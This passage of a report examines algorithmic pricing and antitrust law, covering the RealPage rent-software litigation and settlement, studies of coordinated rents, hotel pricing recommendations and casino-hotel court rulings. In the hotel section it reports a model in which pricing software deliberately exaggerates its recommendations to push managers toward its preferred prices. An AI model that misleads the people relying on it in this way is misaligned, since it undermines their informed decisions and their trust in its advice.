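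The FTC separately alleged that Amazon has an algorithm that copies competitors' prices to the penny, both up and down. According to a passage of the complaint quoted by GeekWire, Amazon uses it to discipline rivals who offer discounts, so that cutting prices lowers their margins without bringing them more business. This resembles the punishments in the simulations, except that people allegedly designed this response on purpose.

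A federal district court held that the complaint plausibly alleges that Amazon's use of the price-copying algorithm violates Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolization. This ruling allows the claim to go forward but does not establish that the allegations are true. The challenge to Nessie rests on a different claim of unfair competition, according to *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts*, a note by the law firm BCLP.

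### Apartment rents in recession and recovery

Owners of large US apartment buildings often hire management companies, many of which use software that recommends a rent for each unit. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They identified adopters of such software by hand from archived conference surveys, software companies' announcements and management companies' social media pages. By 2019, their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million units, and about a quarter of the buildings and a third of the units used pricing software. Most used YieldStar, from the software company RealPage, or Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017.

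Calder-Wang and Kim consider two ways software could affect rents. It could help each landlord respond sooner to changes in demand, or it could recommend the rents that maximize its users' joint profit. During a boom, both would lead users to charge higher rents and leave more units empty than other landlords, who are slow to notice that they could charge more. The two differ in a recession, when landlords who respond quickly would cut rents and fill their buildings, while landlords who coordinate would still have higher rents and more vacancies.

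They compared adopters with other buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. Adopters had lower rents and higher occupancy from 2008 to 2010, but higher rents and lower occupancy in the recovery from 2014 to 2016. The software therefore helped landlords respond to demand, so high rents among its users in a boom are not enough to show coordination.

Calder-Wang and Kim found no sign in rents before adoption that management companies had adopted the software in buildings whose rents were about to change anyway. The pattern also remained when they predicted adoption from how widely landlords used such software in the other metropolitan areas where a building's management company operated. Because they knew each building's manager only as of 2019, they may have wrongly counted some buildings as early adopters, which would tend to make the estimated differences too small.

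One study of apartment rents looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods where different shares of buildings used the same software. Adopters charged higher rents and had lower occupancy where more of their neighbours used the same product. If the software only sped up each landlord's response to demand, rents and occupancy should have risen or fallen together as more buildings adopted it. Neighbours' use of a competing company's product had no statistically significant effect. Unusually strong demand would not explain the result, because it should have filled the buildings. Higher costs could explain it if they happened to be most common where the software was most used.

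### Testing for joint profit

Calder-Wang and Kim then estimated renters' demand in ten cities. When a typical building raises its rent by 1 percent, it loses about 3.3 percent of its demand. When all the apartment buildings in the data raise their rents by 1 percent, they lose only about 1.3 percent, because renters have fewer places to go. A landlord who wants to maximize the buildings' joint profit will therefore choose a larger markup over cost than one who considers only a single building.

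Nobody outside the firms can observe the cost of renting out one more apartment, so Calder-Wang and Kim inferred it from rents. For each hypothesis, they calculated the markup that landlords would have chosen and subtracted it from the actual rent to get an implied cost. If the hypothesis is wrong, the implied cost will tend to vary with the competition a building faces. For instance, a building may seem cheaper to run because it has many close substitutes, even though substitutes do not affect its running costs.

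For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured joint profit maximization among users of the same software over each owner maximizing its own profit. The test statistic was 2.93 for RealPage's users and 2.67 for LRO's, and values above 1.96 are statistically significant. There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two products. After the merger, the statistic for full coordination among all of RealPage's customers was 1.48, which is not significant. Other evidence suggests that RealPage kept the two products separate at first.

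The estimated effect of coordination on rents grew as more landlords adopted the software:

| Case | Extra markup per unit per month |
|---|---|
| 2009 average | $13.60 |
| 2019 average, the two products separate | $24.90 |
| 2019 average, if all users of both products coordinated | $53.10 |

About 4.2 million units nationally use the software, so $25 per unit a month comes to $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. Calder-Wang and Kim instead give the annual total as about $1.5 billion. They consider their estimate a lower bound because it excludes any increase by landlords who don't use the software but raise their rents when their neighbours do.

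The effect is modest partly because about 79 percent of households that leave one of these buildings over its rent choose rental housing outside the data. The other 21 percent move to another building in the data, but not all of those buildings use the same software. Coordinating landlords as a group therefore keep only a small share of the tenants whom a rent increase drives away.

The test concerns prices and does not show how landlords arrived at them. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the programs, and they list several possible causes besides deliberate coordination. A program could estimate demand while ignoring competitors' responses, or experiment with higher rents at the same time as competing buildings do. Either would make renters look less sensitive to rent than they are. The duopoly with faulty demand estimates reached the joint-profit price this way. Nobody would have planned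 the high rents in such a market, but the owners would still benefit from them.

Their model also treats each year as separate. But a landlord who signs a twelve-month lease today cannot rent the apartment to someone else next month, when demand may be stronger. Software that accounts for this may recommend charging a high rent and accepting a temporary vacancy, even when its calculations include only one building's profit.

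In a preliminary paper, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that landlords who learn more from pooled data may raise or lower their rents even if each maximizes only its own profit. They propose a method to separate this information effect from the effect of collusion. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because banning joint profit maximization would leave the information effect in place, while banning data exchange would also remove information that helps landlords cut rents in a recession.

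### The White House estimate

The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the cost of coordination in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). By its count, nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings used a RealPage algorithm. The council tried to isolate the harm from coordination and did not estimate the software's overall effect, which may include making prices more responsive to market conditions.

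This estimate does not independently confirm Calder-Wang and Kim's result, because the council took its measures of demand from the 2024 version of their paper, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024). When a landlord acting alone raises rent by 1 percent, demand falls by 4.79 percent (an elasticity of −4.79). When all landlords raise rent together, it falls by 1.93 percent (an elasticity of −1.93). The council assumed that coordination moves the elasticity landlords face from −4.79 towards −1.93 in proportion to the share of apartments that use the software.

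A simplified calculation shows how much the result depends on these inputs. If 30 percent of apartments use the software, the assumed elasticity moves from −4.79 to −3.93. Under the standard formula, a landlord's most profitable markup, as a share of the rent, is 1 divided by the absolute value of the elasticity. If costs don't change, the rent therefore rises by about 6 percent. With the values in Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 version, −3.26 and −1.30, the same calculation gives about 11 percent. The council notes that its elasticities stay the same at every rent level, although economic theory says they should change.

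Published estimates also differ. UC Berkeley School of Information's *How Algorithmic Collusion in Rent Pricing Works* gives $3.8 billion for 2023 and more than $800 a year for an affected apartment, while Calder-Wang and Kim estimate $25 a month, or $300 a year. Their estimate seems the better guide to the period they studied, because they modelled which buildings compete with each other instead of assuming a proportional effect. But it ends in 2019, so it cannot show what happened after RealPage had more time to integrate its two products.

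### Hotel managers and recommended prices

In many firms, the software only recommends a price and a person decides whether to use it. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2026) examines this arrangement using detailed data on hotel-room prices. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2022) reports that managers at midsized European hotels could ignore the recommendations they received, and that they adjusted prices after a delay.

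Garcia and colleagues used these delays to estimate how sensitive guests are to price. Suppose the software detects stronger demand on Monday and recommends a higher price, but the manager doesn't change the price until Wednesday. Comparing bookings before and after the change helps separate the effect of the price from the effect of the demand that prompted the recommendation.

The delays also cost the hotel money. Managers struggle to keep up with the number of recommendations, according to the University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*. A hotel may sell several types of room for every night over many months, and each combination of room type and night can need a new price whenever demand changes.

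The software and the manager share the goal of raising the hotel's earnings, but their incentives conflict because only the manager bears the effort of changing a price. In the model in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, the software responds by biasing its recommendations, and managers end up setting worse prices.

For example, suppose a hotel loses x²/10 euros of revenue when its price is x euros away from the best one, and the manager values the effort of changing the price at €10. The current price is €100 and the best price is €108, so the hotel loses €6.40 by leaving it alone. A manager who knew this would not change it. But if the software recommends €112 and the manager believes it, the loss appears to be €14.40, and the manager switches to €112. The new price is €4 too high, so the hotel now loses €1.60 instead of €6.40. It gains €4.80 from a change that took €10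 worth of the manager's effort.

A manager in this position makes every final decision, but relies on a recommendation that the software exaggerates to influence that decision. Ignoring the software more often might not help, because the software could then exaggerate further. The manager also cannot easily detect the bias without an independent estimate of the best price.

Garcia and colleagues used their model to estimate a hotel's losses from biased recommendations and its possible gains from fully automated pricing. The gains are harder to establish than the delays, because they depend on how well the model predicts the prices and bookings that automation would produce. Guests might pay more or less under automation. The result could also differ if competing hotels automated at the same time, as it did for German gas stations when both stations in a duopoly adopted software. Managers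 who are slow to change prices may lose money for their own hotel while making it harder for competing programs to settle on high prices.

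## The RealPage cases: who set the rents

Much like the hotel managers, landlords who use RealPage's software receive a recommended price that they can accept or reject. But RealPage also serves their competitors. In a lawsuit filed in August 2024, the US Justice Department alleged that RealPage used competitors' confidential records to calculate each landlord's recommendation.

The main public record is the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), a notice that contains the amended complaint of January 2025, a proposed settlement and the department's explanation of it. Ten states joined the suit. The amended complaint added six landlords, counting Cushman & Wakefield and Pinnacle as one. The description of the software in this record comes from the department, which sued RealPage. RealPage settled without a trial and admitted nothing, so no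 court has tested the department's evidence against it.

### From lease records to a recommended rent

RealPage sold three pricing programs. LRO relies mainly on information about competitors that the landlord types in. The department says landlords have entered both asking rents from rivals' websites and confidential figures from phone calls. AI Revenue Management (AIRM) is the successor to YieldStar and shares much of its code, but RealPage claims that AIRM's forecasts are more precise.

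YieldStar and AIRM collect their data from the software landlords use to track leases and rent payments. The data includes rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and tenants' responses, and occupancy forecasts. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, says RealPage updates it every night. Unlike advertised rents, which anyone can look up, these records show what a rival's tenants pay after discounts and how many of its apartments will soon be empty.

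AIRM uses three predictive models. One estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment. The other two estimate how likely a current tenant is to renew, before and after the landlord approves a renewal offer. The program combines these predictions with other information to recommend a rent for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments), and then prices the individual units.

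For example, suppose a landlord has leased 38 of 40 similar apartments and wants to keep 38 leased. Six leases are about to end, and the program predicts that half of those tenants will renew, so the landlord needs three new ones. If the program predicts four new tenants at a rent of $2,000, three at $2,100 and two at $2,200, it recommends $2,100. If it then receives data showing that nearby buildings are almost full, it may predict three new tenants even at $2,200 and recommend that rent instead.

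According to the Department of Justice, competitors' confidential data affected the recommended rent at two stages. During training, the models learned how renters behave from many landlords' leases. When the program priced a particular building, it also used competitors' rents and expected occupancy. RealPage told one landlord that competitors' data could reveal days on which to raise the rent by $50 instead of $10.

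A faster response to demand could explain such an increase without coordination. But a landlord would normally have to guess how full neighbouring buildings are, and a wrong guess in either direction could benefit renters. One RealPage customer said the software could "eliminate the guessing game".

### Limits on falling rents

Several features allegedly made the recommended rents slower to fall than to rise. The clearest example is how the software treated the market range, which runs from a minimum to a maximum rent calculated from other properties' prices. The department calls the minimum a hard floor and the maximum a soft ceiling, because the software allegedly never recommended a rent below the minimum but could recommend one above the maximum.

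Suppose the range is $1,800 to $2,200. In a slow week, the program calculates that $1,700 would be best for the building but recommends the $1,800 floor. In a busy week, it calculates $2,300 and recommends that. The floor raises the average of the two recommendations from $2,000 to $2,050. It could also persist, because if every property used to calculate it followed the software, none would be the first to charge less.

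Another feature limited how far a recommendation could move from the previous day's. Such a limit favours high rents if it allows larger increases than decreases. For example, if rents could rise by at most 3 percent a day and fall by at most 1 percent, a rent could go from $2,000 to $2,060 in one day but would take three days to come back down. Another rule raised the recommended rent once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy.

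The software could also lower the target number of new leases. In the example with 40 apartments, cutting the target from three to two would raise the recommended rent from $2,100 to $2,200 and leave one more apartment empty.

RealPage also allegedly pressed landlords to stop offering discounts, such as a free month. A tenant with an advertised rent of $2,000 a month and one month free on a one-year lease pays an average of $1,833 a month. Ending the offer raises that average by 9 percent while the advertised rent stays the same.

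The complaint quotes RealPage as saying that its tool curbs landlords' instinct to respond to weak markets by "dramatically lowering price". This seems to conflict with Calder-Wang and Kim's finding that landlords with pricing software charged less than similar landlords without it from 2008 to 2010. Both could be true if landlords with the software cut rents more than other landlords did, but less than they would have without its curb on price cuts. AIRM is also newer than YieldStar, so evidence from those years may have little bearing on AIRM.

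### Accepting and rejecting a rent

Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the department alleges that RealPage made rejecting one slower and harder than accepting it. A busy property manager would therefore tend to follow the recommendations, whereas a busy hotel manager tends to leave the old price in place.

Landlords could also turn on automatic acceptance. The software then applied each recommendation that met certain conditions, such as staying within a maximum increase or decrease. RealPage allegedly pushed its customers to use this setting. A landlord who used it had approved a range of possible rents in advance and might not look at any particular one.

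RealPage's pricing advisors worked with landlords on rents, occupancy and software settings. The complaint alleges that they served as a "check and balance" on property managers, to make them accept more of the software's recommendations. The department also says that RealPage monitored whether landlords complied. If this is right, a manager who wanted to charge less than the software recommended might have to justify this to RealPage.

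A count of accepted recommendations would not fully measure this influence. The American Antitrust Institute notes the department's allegation that recommendations can raise market rents even when landlords reject them. In the Institute's hypothetical example, RealPage recommends a 20 percent increase to every customer in a market, and each customer rejects the recommendation but still raises rents by 10 percent.

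This would not work if landlords ignored one another. At $2,200, a landlord could attract tenants by charging a little less, just as either firm in the duopoly could gain by undercutting the joint-profit price. Each landlord needs a reason to expect the others to keep their rents up. Knowing that the others probably received a similar recommendation could provide one.

### What the people involved expected

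The alleged agreements matter legally because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade but doesn't prohibit high prices as such. The Department of Justice alleged that RealPage and the landlords agreed to share confidential data and use it to set rents, and that they also agreed to use the software to align their pricing. Each landlord signed its own contract with RealPage, which makes RealPage the hub and the competing landlords the spokes.

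The department cited statements by people at RealPage to argue that they foresaw the result. One vice president said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". He also said there was a greater good in everybody succeeding than in competing in a way that "keeps the entire industry down". RealPage said that a rising tide raises all ships, and the department alleges that landlords also used the phrase.

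Some landlords described similar aims. One said its first goal was not to be the reason rents fell in any particular area, and its strategy was to hold steady and watch its competitors. A firm can adopt such a strategy without an agreement with anyone else. But the strategy would fit well with software that shows the firm what its competitors are charging and seldom recommends a cut.

These quotations are stronger evidence of what people hoped the software would do than of what it did. RealPage was selling a product and may have exaggerated its power over rents, and the Department of Justice chose statements that helped its case. In announcing the lawsuit, the department quoted a landlord who had described a RealPage product as "classic price fixing". The amended complaint shows that this landlord was discussing a different product from the one another landlord had just praised for removing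 guesswork.

The department also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for such software. RealPage estimated that it had at least 80 percent of that market and attributed its lack of true competitors mainly to its data from real leases. The department argued that a rival could not match this data without making similar agreements with landlords. A landlord could leave RealPage, but would then have to choose from a few smaller suppliers or do without such software.

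RealPage denies wrongdoing. Its lawyer Stephen Weissman said the company settled to avoid long litigation and give its customers certainty, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. He also welcomed the department's willingness to "bless the legality" of changes that RealPage had already made or planned. The settlement does not establish that RealPage's old design was illegal, and on Weissman's account it mainly confirmed a new one.

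### The settlement with RealPage

On 24 November 2025, RealPage and the department asked the federal court in North Carolina to approve a settlement. It requires no damages. Its main terms cover the data and features the department had objected to, and RealPage had 180 days from the court's first order on the settlement to make most of the changes.

| Part of the software | What the settlement requires |
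|---|---|
| Competitors' confidential data in daily recommendations | RealPage may not use it, with limited exceptions |
| Competitors' confidential data in training | It must be at least 12 months old and not from leases still in effect |
| Floor and ceiling | Landlords can let rents go as far below the floor as above the ceiling |
| Limit on daily changes | The same percentage up and down, set by the landlord |
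| Target number of leases | The software may round it but not otherwise reduce it |
| Increase at target occupancy | It may depend only on the property's own information |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must set its own limits |
| Rejecting a recommendation | RealPage may not impede it or reward acceptance |

In the earlier example, if the landlord lets recommendations go 5 percent above the $2,200 ceiling, the new rule for the floor would also let recommendations go 5 percent below $1,800, to $1,710. The recommendation in the slow week would then fall from $1,800 to $1,710, close to the $1,700 that the program calculates as best.

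The age limit follows from the length of a typical lease. The Department of Justice cites official figures showing that 12 months is the most common term and that only about 7 percent of leases are longer. By the time RealPage can train a model on data from a one-year lease, the lease has ended. The settlement normally excludes data from a longer lease until the lease ends, but it treats data at least 16 months old as no longer active.

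The settlement also allows the three current AIRM models to distinguish between states but not between cities, and bars new models trained on competitors' confidential data from distinguishing between places at all. Only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer, may learn from competitors' rents. These limits should stop RealPage from using old leases to calculate the going rent in a neighbourhood.

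New buildings are an exception because they have no history to learn from. If a property has less than two years of data and its owner has no comparable property, RealPage may use confidential data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It may not use the same data for competing buildings in one area. The software may also use some confidential survey data that RealPage collected before the end of September 2024.

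RealPage may not pass competitors' confidential information to a customer through the pricing software in any form, even aggregated or anonymized, apart from the old survey data. A landlord can still learn from an average of ten anonymous buildings that the neighbours are nearly full, so hiding the names would protect the other landlords' privacy without restoring much uncertainty about competition.

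The department selects a monitor, paid by RealPage, who can inspect the code and question employees for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four. If the department decides within five years that the settlement has not fully repaired the harm, it can ask the court for further remedies.

Dixon (2026) reported on 19 May, in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, that the judge had approved the settlement. WSOC-TV described the approved document as a final judgment of nearly 40 pages. Federal law requires a period of public comment before a court enters such a judgment, and the Department of Justice had filed its response to the comments. The approval ended the federal government's claims against RealPage but not those of renters or of states that had not settled, because the settlement expressly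 leaves both free to sue.

### Judgments against landlords

The Justice Department has also settled with several of the landlords. It proposed judgments against Cortland in January 2025 and Greystar in August 2025, according to its list of filings. *Final Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, ended the federal claims against Greystar on 2 March 2026.

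Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, a deal that was still awaiting approval in March, according to Courthouse News Service. The payment comes to about $8.50 for each of the more than 820,000 apartments Greystar manages, though many are presumably outside the nine states.

LivCor also reached two settlements. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) would resolve the federal claims against it without an admission. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026) concerns the claims of nine states, which LivCor agreed to pay $7 million. The judge had entered the consent judgment by 26 June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

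The Department of Justice proposed a judgment against Willow Bridge in July 2026 and one against Pinnacle in September. In its explanation of the second, the department alleges that Pinnacle and other users understood that adopting RealPage's software would probably align their pricing. Because Pinnacle settled, the department does not have to prove in court that Pinnacle foresaw this.

The Willow Bridge terms in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) show what landlords could decide for themselves. Willow Bridge may not use its own pricing program, RaMi, to pool confidential data from properties with different owners. It may not agree with a competitor, even tacitly, to use a particular program. It also may not attend RealPage's user meetings, where competing landlords allegedly discussed their pricing strategies.

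Willow Bridge may not use another company's software if the software's models were trained on competitors' confidential data, however old. The exception is software that complies with the RealPage judgment, which allows training on data more than a year old. This exception gives some support to the view of RealPage's lawyer that the settlement approved the company's new design.

### Objections to the settlement

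The American Antitrust Institute objects that RealPage can still collect confidential data from competing landlords, though it can no longer use most of that data in daily recommendations. The institute also sees a gap in the rule for information that landlords enter themselves. A landlord could find out its competitors' future rents by phone and type them in, and the software could use them to recommend a rent.

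The settlement's wording partly supports this objection. The ban on using competitors' data in daily recommendations does not cover data that a landlord enters. However, RealPage may not train its models on such data, contrary to the institute's claim, or show it to other landlords. Each landlord would have to collect the information separately to recreate the old pool. As the institute acknowledges, exchanging the information could itself break antitrust law, but the authorities would have to discover the phone calls.

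The institute also finds the key term "Subject Property" ambiguous. The settlement defines it as a property for which the software recommends rents, and restricts data from properties with a different owner. Suppose landlords A and B both use the software. If the term covers only the building being priced, RealPage may not use B's confidential data to price A's building. If it covers every building that uses the software, RealPage could argue that the restriction protects only landlords who don't use the software, and that it may still use B's data to price A's building.

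The second reading would defeat the purpose of the settlement, and the institute itself thinks other parts of the text favour the first. The Department of Justice also explained that recommendations must rest on an owner's own confidential data or on public information. Under the settlement, the court must interpret unclear terms in light of their aim of restoring competition. A court would therefore probably reject the second reading, but RealPage could gain time by arguing for it. The institute points to Ticketmaster, where the department went back to court ten years after a 2010 settlement to clarify terms it already considered clear.

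A more basic objection is that competitors can still use the same pricing rules. Even without confidential data, a program could recommend high rents to all its users, who would know that their competitors were probably getting similar advice. The institute argues that the department has not explained how the settlement would prevent this.

When a building has too little data of its own, RealPage sometimes uses an artificial demand curve. Under the settlement, it may no longer use the same curve for competing landlords in one metropolitan area, but competing landlords may still use the same models and the same method of turning predictions into rents. The limits on training data would not necessarily prevent faulty demand estimates like those in the duopoly, either.

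The institute therefore asks the department to keep watching rents in the affected markets and to reopen the case if they stay above the competitive level. The five-year clause would allow this, but the competitive level is hard to estimate. The monitor can check that the code does not use a forbidden number, but this would not show that rents had become competitive.

### The renters' case in Tennessee

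Renters had sued RealPage and many landlords before the Justice Department did, and federal judges combined their cases into a class action in Nashville, Tennessee. US antitrust law lets people recover three times their losses, so the renters could win money that the federal settlement with RealPage doesn't provide. They still have to prove their case, and they can't use RealPage's consent to that settlement as evidence against the company.

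On 28 December 2023, Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw let the claims about ordinary apartment buildings proceed. He considered it plausible that the landlords had agreed with one another, because each allegedly gave RealPage its confidential data knowing that competitors did the same and that RealPage would use the data to recommend rents to all of them. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish that an agreement existed.

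Courts treat ordinary price fixing as automatically illegal, but he declined to treat the alleged scheme that way, partly because the renters had not alleged that the landlords gave up all control over their prices to RealPage. The renters would instead have to show that the arrangement harmed competition on balance, a standard called the rule of reason. The landlords' power to reject a recommendation made the renters' case harder to win, but it did not defeat the claim that the landlords had agreed to coordinate.

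### Coordinated by design

Probably nobody at RealPage or at a landlord's office chose most of the individual rents the way a shopkeeper picks a price. The software calculated them, and with automatic acceptance a rent could reach tenants without anyone reviewing it first.

But people chose how the software would calculate rents. RealPage decided to combine competitors' confidential records, and its customers supplied those records. If the department is right about the features, someone at RealPage also decided that recommendations could go above the market range but not below it. Unlike in the fly book case, the reaction to competitors was part of the product, and an executive described landlords moving in unison as a likely result.

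The people involved could also have stopped the process. RealPage agreed to change the disputed features within months, and a landlord could have refused to share its data or charged less than the software recommended. One landlord's refusal would have had little effect on the city's rents, but RealPage could change the recommendations for all its customers at once.

The record therefore fits coordination that people designed better than coordination that arose by accident among independent programs. The evidence is stronger on the software's design than on its effect on rents. The department's quotations and the list of features cannot show how much of a tenant's rent came from coordination and how much from strong demand, which a landlord without the software would also have noticed eventually. A landlord that joined RealPage's user meetings and discussed pricing strategy with competitors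 may also have known more about the coordination than one that bought the software to save its managers work.

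## How courts and lawmakers treat prices set by software

The renters' case in Tennessee depends on whether the landlords agreed with one another. Most American lawsuits over pricing software also depend on whether there was an agreement, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers a "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy", and courts read these words together as requiring one. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed what counts as an agreement in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). The usual descriptions include a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

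### Why tacit collusion is legal

Tacit collusion involves no such commitment. American courts call it conscious parallelism and treat it as lawful. A judge who wanted to ban it would have to order firms to ignore their rivals' prices or to charge less than their most profitable price.

Tacit collusion between independent programs falls outside Section 1 for the same reason. Suppose two shops each buy a learning program without consulting each other, and the programs learn to punish price cuts, as the programs of Calvano and colleagues did. Buyers pay close to the cartel price, but neither shop has promised the other anything.

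Customers who suspect a real agreement rarely have a recording or an email to prove it, so courts let them rely on circumstantial evidence. Besides similar behaviour, they must show "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, actions that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. The Third Circuit accepts that the first two may prove little in a market with few sellers, where fear of retaliation can explain them. Fast software strengthens that fear because a rival's program can respond to a price cut within minutes, which makes high prices easier to explain without an agreement.

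### Las Vegas: separate licences

Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about the same hotel software. Cendyn sells programs that recommend room rates at least once a day. Casino-hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and in Atlantic City used them, and guests in both cities sued.

The Las Vegas guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software's prices, but dropped this claim on appeal. They then argued only that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices. Judge Bea (2025) rejected this argument for the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. Each licence required Cendyn to supply software and the hotel to pay for it. It didn't fix room prices or stop the hotel from using other software, so it didn't restrain competition for guests.

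Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late check-out, but each still wants to win guests from the others. The comparison fits information about guests better than it fits recommended prices, because a program that advises competitors can calculate the prices that maximize their joint profit. In the duopoly, a shared adviser could recommend a price of 1 to both firms. As Bea's reasoning implies, each firm would still gain by charging 0.75, but a firm that accepted the advice without checking would not discover this.

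The ruling is narrow. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to price another's rooms, and Bea wrote that the analysis might change if they had. He also left open whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to another company. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 20 April 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The refusal leaves the ruling in force but does not endorse it.

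### Atlantic City: an alleged agreement

In September 2024, a district judge dismissed the Atlantic City guests' claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, because the hotels had adopted the software over a 14-year period, the guests had not alleged that the software pooled the hotels' data, and each hotel still controlled its own prices. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on 29 July 2026.

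The court thought the hotels' different adoption dates might not matter. The guests alleged that the conspiracy began only in 2018, when all the hotels were already using the software, and hotels that adopted it years apart could still have started coordinating at the same time.

The court also read the complaint differently on confidential data. The guests alleged that the software continuously collected each hotel's non-public prices and occupancy and processed them with competitors' data to recommend a rate to each hotel. They also alleged that every hotel knew the others were supplying such data. The court didn't require the guests to explain how the software combined the data, because they could hardly know this before Cendyn had to disclose its records.

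The hotels' results gave further support. Between 2017 and 2019, their occupancy allegedly fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. In 2022 they allegedly rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 at prices 25 percent higher, which implies about 19 percent more room revenue. One hotel, Hard Rock, opened only in 2018 and did not fit the pattern.

An ordinary hotel might be pleased with such figures, but a casino-hotel also earns money when its guests gamble. Suppose a hotel can rent 100 rooms at $100 or 90 rooms at $115. The higher price brings in $350 more from the rooms. But if each occupied room also brings $50 to the casino, renting ten fewer rooms loses the casino $500, and the hotel ends up $150 worse off.

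The Third Circuit thought that high room rates made sense only if each hotel expected the others not to undercut it, and said it could "think of no other explanation". Another possible explanation is that filling rooms to bring in gamblers had become less important. According to industry figures cited in the same opinion, the casinos' share of total revenue fell from about 72 percent in 2017 to about 55 percent in 2019, while the rooms' share rose from 11 to about 19 percent, although higher room rates would themselves explain part of this shift.

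The Las Vegas guests described a similar change of objective, from filling rooms to earning more profit from higher rates. Judge Bea saw nothing anticompetitive in it, because economists assume that firms maximize profit. The Third Circuit considered whether such a change would have been profitable for a hotel acting alone, which is closer to the question an economist would ask.

The Atlantic City ruling relies entirely on the allegations in the guests' complaint. As in the Tennessee case, the Third Circuit assumed that the allegations were true and decided only whether they made an agreement plausible. It stressed that it was drawing no conclusions about how the software works and that the guests would face a higher burden later. Santoni (2026) reported in *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit* on 5 October that the court had refused the hotels' request to reconsider.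 The case now returns to the district court.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences raised prices | Hotels agreed to follow the software |
| Competitors' confidential data | No allegation of sharing | Allegedly pooled to recommend rates |
| Alleged acceptance rate | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Rejecting a price | Requires permission | Requires permission, and Cendyn scores hotels on overrides |
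| Result | Claim dismissed | Claim goes ahead |

Arnold & Porter consider the rulings largely compatible because the guests made different claims and alleged different facts. They count the 90 percent acceptance rate among these differences, but the Las Vegas guests had alleged the same rate. The cases differ more clearly in the agreement, the pooled data and the scoring.

### When a right to refuse a price is real

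Nobody in the Atlantic City case disputed that the hotels had the final say over their prices. But the guests alleged that Cendyn reserved overrides for times of "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it used them. Only selected employees could reject a price. The Third Circuit said that these obstacles, and the rate at which the hotels accepted recommended prices, supported the inference that the hotels had agreed to follow the software. It added that such a claim might well fail if hotels routinely departed from the recommended prices.

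Bea looked first at what the contract required. In his view, a hotel that may reject every recommendation is still free to compete, even if it accepts nine in ten because it trusts the software or wants to save effort. But he agreed that the right to refuse is no defence for competitors who have agreed with one another to follow the same advice. So in both courts, an override matters mainly as evidence about an agreement.

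The acceptance rate alone is weak evidence, because a manager who checks every price and finds nine in ten sensible has the same rate as one who rejects a tenth of them at random. Better evidence would be whether hotels undercut the recommended price when they had many empty rooms, how long an override took, and what happened to managers with low scores. If Cendyn or the managers' employers put pressure on low scorers, managers were less free to refuse recommended prices than the contract suggests.

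### Laws written for pricing software

California amended its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, in October 2025, effective January 2026. The amendment, the California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more firms that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. The data need not be confidential, so a program that collects prices from rivals' websites could qualify.

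AB 325 prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another firm to adopt the algorithm's recommended price, whether or not competitors have agreed on anything. The statute doesn't define coercion, so courts will have to decide whether a vendor coerces its customers by scoring their overrides of recommended prices.

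An earlier draft of California's AB 325 would have gone further than the enacted law and banned any pricing algorithm that used, or had learned from, competitors' non-public data. That would have been stricter than RealPage's settlement, which allows training on old data. *California Legislature Passes AB 325* (2025), from the office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry, describes later amendments as limiting liability to cases where a business is forced to follow the algorithm. The enacted text is broader than that, since a firm that willingly joins a conspiracy is also liable.

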